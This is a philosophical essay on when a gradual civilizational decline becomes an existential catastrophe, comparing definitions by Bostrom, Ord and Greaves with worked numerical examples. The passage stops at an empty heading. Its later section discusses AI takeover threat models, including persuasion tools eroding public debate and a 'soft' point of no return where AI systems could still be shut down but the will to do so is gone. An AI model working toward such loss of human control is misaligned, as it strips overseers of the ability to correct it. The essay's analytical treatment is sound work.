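# Locating the point of no return in gradual civilizational decline

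## What existential-risk definitions ask of a slow decline

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that destroys all or most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Philosophers use the idea to distinguish disasters from which humanity never recovers from those that are terrible but not permanent. The usual examples are sudden, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. A gradual decline, made up of many small steps, fits the idea less well because there may be no moment at which recovery becomes impossible.

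Suppose a worldwide civilization loses one percent of its capacity (what its people can grow, build, repair and teach) every year. In the first year a few bridges close and a few university departments stop taking students, and nobody calls it a catastrophe. After about 70 years half the capacity has gone, and after 230 years nine tenths. In year 5 an ordinary programme of reform could undo the damage. In year 500 less than one percent remains, nobody alive has seen a working power station, and perhaps no reform could bring the rest back. The recovery probability (the chance, at a given time, that the civilization regains most of what it has lost) has fallen from near one to near zero, but no single year's figures stand out as the point when the decline became permanent.

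### Setbacks and permanent losses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its present sense in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether they are "endurable" or "terminal". An endurable risk may destroy a great deal, but its victims recover or find ways to cope, whereas a terminal risk kills or irreversibly cripples them. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a life sentence in prison is terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, with a bad outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

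Bostrom's examples of endurable global risks include major worldwide recessions, a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, and a stifling "dark age" that covers the whole planet. The dark age is the closest of these to the civilization losing one percent a year, but it counts as endurable only if it ends. Two such civilizations could decline in step for two centuries, after which one starts to recover in year 201 and the other never does. The decline is then a setback for the first and a permanent loss for the second, though an observer in year 200 might have found no difference between them.

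In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gives the definition that most people now cite. An existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why the definition includes "premature". The heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity, and an extinction that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to a decision.

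A thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows most clearly why permanence should matter so much. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the second war would prevent all the history that could happen in that time. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living sustainably for a billion years would make at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. He is willing to call a delay of several million years "brief" compared with a future that size.

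On this view, the invented civilization could lie in ruins for 100,000 years, many times longer than people have had writing, and still have suffered only a setback, provided that something as good eventually took its place and carried on. "Permanent" therefore has a much stronger meaning here than in ordinary talk about failing states or fallen empires.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This omits the word "permanent", though Greaves points out that Ord's discussion makes clear he still means it. Ord uses "potential" to mean the whole set of futures that remain open to humanity, including those that need technology nobody has invented yet. Philosophers disagree about how to value that set, and some would rather define the catastrophe as a loss of expected value. Ord describes losing this potential as "getting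 locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorts catastrophes by their outcome: a world without people, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form.

### Risk, catastrophe, extinction, global catastrophe

Michael Aird's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (Convergence Analysis, 2020) distinguishes two terms that are often used loosely. An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Aird's example of the confusion is a paper on pandemics whose model gives each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of causing "an existential risk". Read literally, that would mean most such pandemics carry no risk of extinction, which can't be the intended meaning. In a slow decline, the risk and the catastrophe can begin at different times. The civilization losing one percent a year runs an existential risk from the first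 year, since there is some chance that nobody ever reverses the decline, but the catastrophe, if there is one, comes later.

Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, but official and academic sources often treat the two as the same. In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke quotes the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". By that definition, the invented civilization faces no existential risk as long as someone survives the decline. The Act also defines global catastrophic risk, which covers events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization". A slow decline might qualify, but the category doesn't distinguish temporary setbacks from permanent ones.

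Philosophers also use "global catastrophe" loosely. Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) adopts a rough scale from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, on which 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage is too little to qualify, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough, and the range between is deliberately vague. Most global catastrophes are not existential, because humanity recovers from them. According to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse counts as existential only if it is irreversible as well as global. Aird adds that some existential catastrophes would not be global catastrophes, because they would cause no sudden spike in deaths or economic damage.

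The scale doesn't specify a period over which to count losses, which makes slow decline hard to classify. Suppose a world economy that produces $100 trillion a year shrinks by one percent annually. After four years, it has produced nearly $10 trillion less in total than it would have if output had held steady. That cumulative loss almost qualifies as a global catastrophe. If each year's drop is counted separately, the decline never qualifies, because output never falls by more than $1 trillion in a year.

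### Which of Bostrom's classes can arrive slowly

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Speed is part of the definition of two of these. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. A whimper is an advanced "posthuman" civilization evolving "gradually but irrevocably" until the things people value have completely or almost completely disappeared. The invented civilization is closest to a crunch, in which human life goes on but never develops much further. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs. He advised keeping them in mind without giving them a leading role, and reconsidering if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

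The 2013 paper replaced this scheme with one built around technological maturity, Bostrom's term for reaching close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It has four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets there, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can feasibly put right.
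- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects, and later developments ruin those prospects for good.

None of these definitions mentions speed, so a slow process could in principle satisfy any of them. The civilization losing one percent a year fits best under permanent stagnation, which Bostrom divides into three types. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity permanently loses much of its present economic and technological capability, whether over a week or five centuries. In plateauing, progress levels off far below maturity, which is slow almost by nature and need not involve losing anything. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers repeatedly until humanity dies out. Each fall might be quick, but no single fall is the catastrophe, since humanity recovers from all but the last.

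Bostrom doubts all three. He expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain why they wouldn't. He suggests some possible reasons, such as the permanent destruction of a resource that recovery depends on. His argument against plateauing and recurrent collapse is more general. He thinks that the more time passes, the less likely humanity is to remain between bare survival and technological maturity. Eventually it either reaches maturity or falls into a collapse it can't recover from, perhaps even extinction. If he is right, a half-ruined civilization is unlikely to stay that way forever, and calling its decline permanent is a forecast about which of these outcomes it will eventually reach.

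Flawed realization can also come slowly in a different and more troubling way. In what Bostrom calls ephemeral realization, humanity reaches maturity and at first uses it well, but the excellent state is unsustainable and bound to degenerate. He imagines small fractures in the original arrangement that later split humanity into competing factions, with no way of reuniting them. The decline may take ages, but what makes it irreversible is in place before anything has visibly declined. Bostrom described a similar danger in his 2002 discussion of whimpers, warning that near-term choices might put humanity on a track that leads inevitably to such an ending, and that the only feasible way to avoid it may be never to start. In the other version, unconsummated realization, a mature civilization never puts its technology to good use. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines without consciousness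 have replaced biological minds, and the definition allows that replacement to happen piecemeal.

Subsequent ruination could also be slow. Bostrom includes it mostly for completeness, because he thinks it is unlikely and believes people today can do nothing about it except get the earlier stages right.

Critics object that these classes are too broad. The pseudonymous writer Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complains that they count a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies as an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue more broadly that abstract and ambiguous definitions in this field often hide moral and empirical assumptions. The objection is strong against plateauing, where people might lose nothing they ever had, but much weaker against the invented civilization, whose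 people are plainly worse off by year 230 whatever one thinks about settling other stars.

Arepo also objects to the word "permanent". Even Ord says that dystopias must end eventually, and that humanity is then more likely to fall further than to rise. In that case, Arepo argues, nearly all the loss comes from dying out too early, and "unrecoverable" adds nothing. This seems to leave most of the difficulty in place, because one would still want to know when early extinction became the likely outcome, which is the same as asking when a declining civilization passed the point of no return.

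### Dating a catastrophe that takes its time

When a loss comes long after its cause, it can be unclear which of them is the catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that escape is impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. They are inclined to call the start of the regime the existential catastrophe, because after that it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

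Ord likewise dates a climate catastrophe by when it becomes unavoidable or nearly so. As Aird quotes him, his main worry is that actions this century might all but lock in a later disaster, rather than that warming would end humanity this century. This century could then still be the time of the catastrophe, because it would be "the time when humanity's potential is destroyed". Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years therefore includes delayed disasters whose point of no return falls within that period. The point of no return is the first time when no available intervention gives an acceptable chance of recovery.

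Ord's rule is sensible, but it only partly applies to slow decline. In both of these cases, something locks in the outcome and then continues without further help, whether the regime's surveillance or the gases already in the air. The civilization losing one percent a year has no such mechanism, at least as described so far. Its people repeat the same mistakes every year and could, in principle, stop in any of them. The rule gives a date only if something takes that choice away from them. Even then the date may be vague, and if the sorites argument holds (no single small step makes the difference, so no number of them can), there may be no date at all.

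Ord compares catastrophes that cause no visible harm at the time to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, yet the parents may have locked in a catastrophic outcome for the child's life. Ord uses this comparison to explain why freezing civilization at its present level, for example by irrevocably giving up further technological progress, could count as an existential catastrophe. The comparison also fits slow decline, though Ord doesn't apply it that way. A child who starts school at seven instead of five catches up, but catching up is much harder for one who starts at fifteen. At some point the child can no longer make up for the parents' neglect, though no specific age marks the change.

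Aird concludes that an existential catastrophe need not be a distinct event or look catastrophic. Humanity could lose its potential slowly, or without anyone noticing. People might even welcome the change. Ord's "desired dystopias" include worlds that never recognise some great injustice and so keep committing it, and worlds that permanently adopt a single fundamentalist religion. Aird also cites the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described a world that gradually goes wrong, perhaps with no particular point at which people agree that it has.

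On Aird's reading, the invented civilization's decline can count as an existential catastrophe even though it is slow and quiet. But this reading also takes away the usual ways of telling that a catastrophe has happened. Societies ordinarily learn by trial and error, and Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that existential risks don't allow this, because there is no next time. In a gradual decline, trial and error seems to work for decades, since people survive each bad year and can try something else in the next one. The year it stops working may look much like the year before.

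Three questions remain. The first is what should count as permanent, if even 100,000 years of ruin may be only a delay. The second is what could make a loss permanent, if Bostrom is right that people would normally rebuild. The third is who could know in time that a loss is permanent. Greaves observes that even someone writing just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last, and people in year 200 of a slow decline would have less evidence.

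## How much must be lost, and how permanently

A declining civilization suffers an existential catastrophe when it loses all or most of its long-term potential. Dating that loss requires deciding what potential is, how large a loss counts as "most" of it, and how long the loss has to last. People who write about existential risk disagree on all three. These disagreements seldom matter for a sudden disaster, but for a slow decline they can move the date by decades or determine whether the decline counts as an existential catastrophe at all.

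### Three readings of "potential"

Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves considers three ways of filling the gap.

On the simplest reading, potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. It can fall but never rise, because a future that is impossible today can't become possible tomorrow. Greaves gives the example of skipping a party and perhaps losing forever a life with the soulmate you would have met there. A catastrophe is then any event that drastically lowers this value, and it is irreversible by definition.

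Hardly anything makes a future strictly impossible, which is a problem for this reading. You might meet the same person some other way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. Counting only "live" possibilities would not help, because a live possibility is presumably one that isn't too improbable, and the reading was meant to avoid probabilities.

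Greaves also has a test case that doesn't depend on exotic physics, "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is still about as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost almost nothing. Greaves takes that as a reason to reject the reading, since a 1% chance of escape hardly stops the takeover from being a catastrophe.

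Slow decline makes the problem worse. A ruined civilization with one chance in a million of rebuilding would still have its full potential, and would lose all of it when that chance disappeared. The catastrophe would have a sharp date, but that date would come long after nearly all the damage.

The second reading uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship nothing. If the takeover cuts the chance of a free future from 80% to 1%, expected value falls from 80 to 1, which is clearly a catastrophe. Greaves favours this reading. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, means expected value, and that official definitions would be less confusing without the word.

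The third reading is expected value assuming that humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects it because this assumption excludes many of the scenarios that worry people, which are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well.

Her objection is a good one, but in a slow decline the third reading also makes a distinction that expected value misses. Imagine two civilizations, each with a 5% probability of recovery. In one, no policy would bring back what people have lost. In the other, a competent programme of reform would almost certainly work, and the figure is 5% only because hardly anyone expects people to adopt it. By expected value the two are equally ruined, but on the third reading only the first has lost its potential.

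The point of no return is closer to the third reading, because it depends on which interventions are available, not on which ones people are likely to choose. A civilization could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense long before it passed the point of no return, and still recover by doing something nobody expected.

### Two catastrophes in one regime

Cotton-Barratt and Ord earlier used a very similar case to argue for expected value. In their Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and leaves only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, with its "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential. The takeover is exactly the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent, so it would be odd not to count it. But if humanity later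 escaped and recovered, the loss would not have been permanent, and it would be odd to call it an existential catastrophe.

They trace the difficulty to treating potential as something that humanity either has or lacks. They instead define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". Under this definition, Example B contains two existential catastrophes if humanity enters the regime and later loses its last hope of escape. Suppose that the chance of a free future is 80% before the takeover, 5% after it, and zero once escape is impossible. The takeover destroys 75 of the original 80 points of expected value, and the later event destroys all of the remaining 5.

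An escape would also count as a separate event, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. It would be a great stroke of luck following a catastrophe, and wouldn't show that the takeover had been harmless. If escapes are counted this way, people living under the regime don't have to wait thousands of years to learn whether they are in an existential catastrophe.

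The alternative is to define the catastrophe by the value humanity actually loses. Greaves thinks this definition is reasonable, though it has strange results. Helping someone across the road changes the timing of other people's lives, and so which children are born. If a descendant of one of those children becomes a world dictator a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't find this absurd, since nobody could have predicted it and the definition gives no one a reason to stop helping strangers. But the definition would be useless for slow decline, because any number of trivial events in the good years might turn out to have been necessary for the eventual ruin, and all of them would qualify equally as the catastrophe.

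### Why discovering a lock-in is not the catastrophe

Expected value depends on probabilities, and it matters whose probabilities are used, as Greaves's "secret lock-in" example shows. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has already made the regime permanent. If the public later discovers this, it will suddenly lose hope, but the future will be no worse than it was the day before, because the catastrophe happened at the takeover.

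A careless definition of catastrophe can mistake the discovery of a loss for the loss itself. Suppose public evidence puts the chance that a regime is permanent at 10%. The future is worth nothing if the regime is permanent and 100 if it isn't, so its expected value is 90. The most familiar way to assess an event is conditioning, which means asking what one should expect after learning that the event has happened. If the event is someone finding convincing proof that the regime is permanent, one should then expect a future worth close to nothing. Expected value has dropped by about 90 points, so the discovery looks like a catastrophe.

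Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which tracks only what the event would cause. Finding proof of a lock-in doesn't cause one, so the regime is still permanent in only 10% of cases. In the other 90%, it is still fragile and the public has found convincing but misleading evidence. Expected value stays at 90 unless the news makes the resistance give up in despair, so the discovery itself isn't a catastrophe. The same distinction between evidence and cause divides philosophers over Newcomb's problem, in which one choice is strong evidence that a prize is waiting but doesn't cause it to be there.

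Greaves admits that this makes little difference in practice. There is plausibly nothing anyone could do to make the bad discovery less likely without also making good news less likely, so nobody would spend money trying. The issue matters more to anyone trying to date a slow decline. If scholars prove in year 300 that recovery has become hopeless, the loss itself may have happened two centuries before the proof.

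Imaging also has to be applied to an event, such as a takeover or a discovery. A slow decline has only thousands of small events, none of which would change expected value much by itself. Another of Greaves's definitions avoids this problem by comparing two dates.

### Measuring the loss between two dates

In her definition 4.4, Greaves replaces the evaluator's evidence with objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. She means chances at the level of ordinary description, where a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics is deterministic. President Kennedy gave a chance of this sort when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". If she meant the chances of fundamental physics instead, and physics is deterministic, whatever actually happens would have had a probability of one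 all along, and no event could ever lower expected value. In secret lock-in, the chance of recovery falls when the regime takes over, and the discovery can't lower it further.

In a compact notation, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t<sub>1</sub> and a later time t<sub>2</sub> if and only if

E<sub>1</sub> − E<sub>2</sub> > α (E<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>1</sub>)

Here E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> are the expected values given the chances at each time. X<sub>1</sub> is the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly at t<sub>1</sub>, so the bracket on the right is the value at stake at that time. α is the "large fraction". Expected value must therefore fall by more than the fraction α of what humanity stood to lose at t<sub>1</sub>. Greaves suggests 90% for α, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

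To apply this to a slow decline, we can treat expected value as proportional to the recovery probability and extinction as worth zero. A future without recovery is then worth no more than extinction, which is a harsh assumption but keeps the arithmetic simple. If the recovery probability falls by 2% of its current level each year, the fraction of the original expected value left after n years is 0.98<sup>n</sup>.

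No single year qualifies as a catastrophe, because each one removes only 2% of the value at stake at the start of that year. Counting from year 0, however, the total loss passes 50% in year 35, when about 49.3% of the value remains, and 90% in year 114, when just under 10% remains. By Greaves's test, this civilization has certainly suffered an existential catastrophe.

The dates depend on where the count starts. A historian who starts in year 50, perhaps because no earlier records survive, gets year 85 for the 50% loss and year 164 for the 90% loss. Both historians apply the definition correctly, since it allows any pair of dates. In the slow decline, the shortest period that qualifies with α at 50% is a little over 34 years, and it can start at any time. Everyone could agree on the date of a sudden takeover. If a coup on one day cut the chance of a good future from 80% to 1%, a loss of nearly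 99%, any period containing that day would qualify under either value of α, however short.

The definition also counts too many catastrophes. With α at 50%, years 0 to 35 contain one, years 35 to 70 contain another, and so on while the decline continues. This is Example B stretched out over centuries. If the recovery probability was 100% in year 0, it falls from about 0.17% to less than 0.09% during the tenth catastrophe, from year 315 to year 350. Under the definition, this is as much an existential catastrophe as the first, even though there was almost no chance of recovery left to lose.

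One fix is to count only from the peak, when expected value was highest, so that each value of α gives a single date. But the definition doesn't require this, and a civilization that has risen and fallen several times has several peaks to choose from. The fix also leaves a wide gap between year 35 and year 114, and we may need a theory of vagueness to decide whether such a gap is a defect or just how words like "catastrophe" work.

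Greaves slightly prefers a definition based on evidence and imaging, because objective chances depend on the level of description and it is unclear whether psychology, economics or some other theory should supply them. But her preferred definition has what she calls a "problem of old catastrophes". If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known it since, then by 2023 the takeover is already part of the evidence. Supposing that it happened changes nothing, so relative to 2023 it doesn't count as a catastrophe. She suggests using the evidence people had before the takeover. That works for a dictatorship with a known starting date, but evidence of a slow decline builds up year by year, so there is no obvious earlier point to go back to. For slow decline, definition 4.4 looks like the better tool, even though its starting date is arbitrary.

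### How large a fraction

Greaves considers the looseness of α a merit, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is loose in the same way. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord also leaves the thresholds vague, but he requires the loss to be so great that "very little remains". He counts cases with "some remote chance of recovery" as existential catastrophes too. "Very little remains" fits a loss of 90% much better than a loss of 50%, which would favour the later date in the example.

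A cut-off like this works best when few outcomes fall near it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, quotes Bostrom as acknowledging that the concept is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful when many futures of intermediate value are about equally plausible.

Slow decline seems likely to produce intermediate futures. A civilization might regain half of what it had, or regain its wealth but not its free institutions. A permanent loss of 45% of its expected value would be enormous, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe even with α at 50%. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of how misleading this cut-off can be. Governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian control would make civilization 5% less valuable at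 every later time. If the undamaged future is worth 100, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Governments that aimed only to minimise existential risk would accept it, because a lasting loss of 5% isn't "drastic".

In reply, Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time, much as a planet's gravity captures anything that comes close enough. Partial recovery would then usually turn into full recovery, and few futures would stay in the middle. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against relying on this. People might never work out what is good, or might find out and not care. Different groups might also divide the available resources and use them for very different ends, leaving the future as a whole somewhere in the middle. These objections are strong enough that a declining civilization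 shouldn't count on a partial recovery becoming a full one. In the middle range, the size of a lasting loss is a better guide to action than whether it exceeds α.

### A setback of a billion years

Even a total loss counts under Bostrom's definition only if it is permanent, and some critics think this requirement is too strict. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that it excludes a civilization that is severely crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers.

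The defenders' best answer is to measure the loss and drop the word "permanent", as Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition does. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* shows how the measurement could work. He draws humanity's future as a curve v(t), whose height is the value being realised at each moment. The total value of the future is the area under the curve from now until humanity ends, and the loss from a setback is the part of that area it removes.

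How much a setback destroys depends on how long the future would otherwise have been. If humanity never leaves the Earth, a setback of a billion years would destroy nearly all of its future, because recovery would come just as the planet became uninhabitable. If people settle around other stars, Ord thinks they could last at least a thousand times as long. A billion years would then be at most 0.1% of that future, and if every year were about equally valuable, the loss would be far too small to count. On either assumption, a civilization that recovers after a thousand years has suffered only a setback.

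This seems a satisfactory answer, but not all the defenders can use it, because some want to keep permanence in the definition. In the same chapter, Ord describes existential catastrophes as ruling out "the chance of a subsequent recovery", which is stricter than his remark about remote chances. Greaves includes permanence in her preferred definition because of a deliberately unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century and tortures them all, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in an early extinction, but it comes from one short period of suffering. She wants a definition that focuses on real existential risks, which threaten to reduce value across the whole future.

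She then has to define permanent loss, because in one sense every loss is permanent, since the suffering will always have happened. She suggests asking, for every later date, whether the future from that date onwards has lost a large part of its expected value. By this test, the suffering of the sadist's victims isn't a permanent loss, because the future from 2200 onwards is as good as it would have been without it.

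Torres's billion-year setback can still meet Greaves's test, because the test concerns expected value. If recovery was very unlikely when the setback began, the expected value of every later period fell at that time. The setback was then an existential catastrophe, and the eventual recovery was a eucatastrophe. Torres's objection succeeds only if the recovery was predictable from the start. For example, a setback might be certain to last 950 million years and then end, leaving 50 million good years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Humanity would lose about 95% of its future, yet on Greaves's test the loss wouldn't be permanent. Torres is right about this case, and requiring permanence gives the wrong answer. But no decline that people could actually face would be much like it, since nobody in the middle of one could be certain of a recovery even a century away.

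### Which future sets the standard

A loss must also involve something valuable, and people disagree about what is valuable. Torres observes that no facts settle what humanity's "potential" means. An anarcho-primitivist, who thinks people should return to hunting and gathering, might see the hypothetical civilization's decline as progress.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp turn this into an objection to the whole approach. Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe measure loss against technological maturity, which Cremer and Kemp regard as the ideal of a small and unrepresentative group. Like Arepo, they object that this puts a billion good years on Earth without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They also ask why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should count a permanent return to life without agriculture as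 a loss of potential.

The defenders reply that their later definitions don't depend on that ideal. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that "value" refers to "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". The curve in Ord's chapter can represent happiness, knowledge, art or the natural environment, and it can count inequality as a cost. But it requires value to be roughly quantitative and to belong to particular times, and it leaves out parts of morality that aren't about value, such as unbreakable rules. Cremer and Kemp accept that the later definitions are value-neutral in theory, but complain that in practice people who use them still describe humanity's potential in terms of settling space and transforming human nature.

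Definition 4.4 also addresses part of the objection by comparing the future with what humanity could expect at t<sub>1</sub>, rather than with the best future imaginable. A society that was never likely to settle space therefore doesn't suffer a catastrophe by staying on Earth. But an unlikely future can still supply most of the expected value if it is valuable enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a spacefaring future worth 10,000 times as much as a good future on Earth, and a 99% chance of the good future on Earth. The spacefaring future then accounts for about 99% of the expected value. Losing that 1% chance would count as an existential catastrophe under definition 4.4, even though nearly everyone could still live the good life they had expected. Whether that is the right result depends on whether the factor of 10,000 is right, and Cremer and Kemp would say that this is the same contested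 assumption.

The same dispute affects the date of the point of no return in a slow decline. The earlier calculation assumed that a future without recovery was worth nothing. The table below changes only the value of that future, on a scale where extinction is worth zero and a recovered civilization is worth 100. The recovery probability still starts at 100% and falls by 2% a year.

| Value of an unrecovered future | Loss passes 50% | Loss passes 90% |
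|---|---|---|
| −50 (worse than extinction) | year 21 | year 46 |
| 0 (no better than extinction) | year 35 | year 114 |
| 20 | year 49 | never |
| 60 | never | never |

Two people could agree on every fact about the decline and still disagree about whether it includes an existential catastrophe. One who thinks life in small farming villages is 60% as good as life in a recovered civilization will never find a catastrophe, even after recovery has become impossible. Another, who expects the unrecovered centuries to be full of famine and cruelty, will find one within a lifetime. The definition is neutral between them, as its defenders say, but it can't be used to date a catastrophe until someone specifies how good each future would be.

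Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which seems sensible for slow decline. A decline that ends in extinction or lasting misery would be a catastrophe on almost any view, so people can look for its point of no return without first agreeing on what an ideal future would be. If the decline ends in a smaller, poorer world whose inhabitants live decently, researchers may agree on when recovery became impossible and still disagree about whether the outcome was an existential catastrophe.

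## Return by whom and by what means

Nobody can say whether recovery has become impossible without specifying who is trying to recover and what they can do. This makes the question less simple than it may seem when compared with judging how good each possible future would be.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people trying to prevent AI from seizing control of the world should plan around the day they lose the ability to change the outcome, which might come years before the day AI has political power. In one of his examples, tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously, so it is already too late to prevent a takeover even though AI doesn't yet rule anyone. Kokotajlo cites Ord's similar view of delayed climate disasters, and adds that the loss of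 influence may be gradual and may already have begun.

### The falling ball

In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, one critic objected that a point of no return "only makes sense relative to a class of interventions". The critic's example was a falling ball and a net of limited strength. The original version gave the net's limit as a force, but gravity pulls on the ball equally hard all the way down, and what grows is the ball's momentum. If air resistance is negligible, a ball of mass m that falls from rest has momentum mgt after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A net that can stop a momentum of p therefore catches the ball only before

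t = p/(mg)

If a one-kilogram ball is dropped above a net that can stop 19.6 kg·m/s of momentum, the point of no return comes after two seconds. A net twice as strong moves it to four seconds. If the ball starts 100 metres up, it lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 kg·m/s. A net that can stop more than that can catch the ball at any height, so the fall has no point of no return.

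The critic also thought it odd to work out the date first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. A government facing a slow decline would make the same mistake if it estimated how many years it had left and then used that estimate to decide how much to spend on its ability to recover.

Kokotajlo agreed and pointed out that his post had already tied the date to a "we", a group of people with some influence now. The critic still doubted that real history contains an identifiable point of no return. He argued that anyone pessimistic about AI should think most of the loss has already happened, some when OpenAI launched and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo replied that his definition excludes such losses, because he measures lost influence against what the group has today.

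That is a good answer for someone choosing a career, which was the post's main use for the idea. The problem is that in a long decline, every generation gets a new date. In year 200 of the one-percent decline, people have 13% of the original capacity and some influence over what happens next, so their point of no return is still ahead of them, even if their ancestors would have said it had passed. Greaves's definition 4.4 has a similar problem with its arbitrary starting date.

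### Setting the date

The critic's objection suggests a general definition. The point of no return is the first time at which no intervention in a set U returns the system to an acceptable state within time T with probability at least β. In symbols, it is the first time t for which

max<sub>u ∈ U</sub> P(u, t, T) < β

Here P(u, t, T) is the probability that intervention u, if begun at time t, brings the system to an acceptable state by time t + T.

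To see how the choices matter, suppose that the best reform programme would make the declining civilization's capacity grow by 2% a year. Each year of reform also brings a 0.5% chance of a war or famine that ends the civilization for good. A state is acceptable if it has the full capacity of year 0. The first row of the table assumes that recovery can take up to 100 years and must have at least a 50% chance of success, and each later row changes one of the assumptions.

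| Growth under reform (U) | Time allowed (T) | Chance required (β) | Last year to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 years | 50% | 197 |
| 3% | 100 years | 50% | 294 |
| 2% | 50 years | 50% | 98 |
| 2% | 200 years | 50% | 272 |
| 2% | 100 years | 90% | 41 |

The decline is the same in every row, yet the date ranges from year 41 to year 294. The date also depends on what people consider "acceptable". If they would settle for half the original capacity, the date in the first row moves from year 197 to year 266.

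U is the hardest of these to specify. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post observed that if U includes everything people physically could do, there is basically no point of no return, since somebody could always type the code for a perfectly safe AI. In the same sense, a villager in the year 500 could build a power station by making the right movements with the right materials. U should therefore contain only what people know how to do or could learn in time.

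It could also leave out whatever people are unwilling to do. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* defines a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". One reader objected that political will fluctuates, so its absence today hardly amounts to a point of no return. The objection seems right, unless something keeps that will from returning within T.

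The choice of T partly determines who has to rebuild. If T is 50 years, many of the people who start the work will live to see it finished. If T is 100,000 years, the rebuilders may know nothing of the civilization they are replacing. Bostrom's idea of permanence requires a very long T. Governments usually care about decades, so the point of no return they calculate could come long before any existential catastrophe.

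A high β also makes the date earlier, and recovery is still likely just after it. In year 42 of the example, the civilization has just passed the point of no return for β = 90%, but its best programme still has nearly a 90% chance of working. Good luck or a new invention could raise that chance above β again. Passing the point means the situation is nearly hopeless only if β is close to zero.

### Where management can still reach safety

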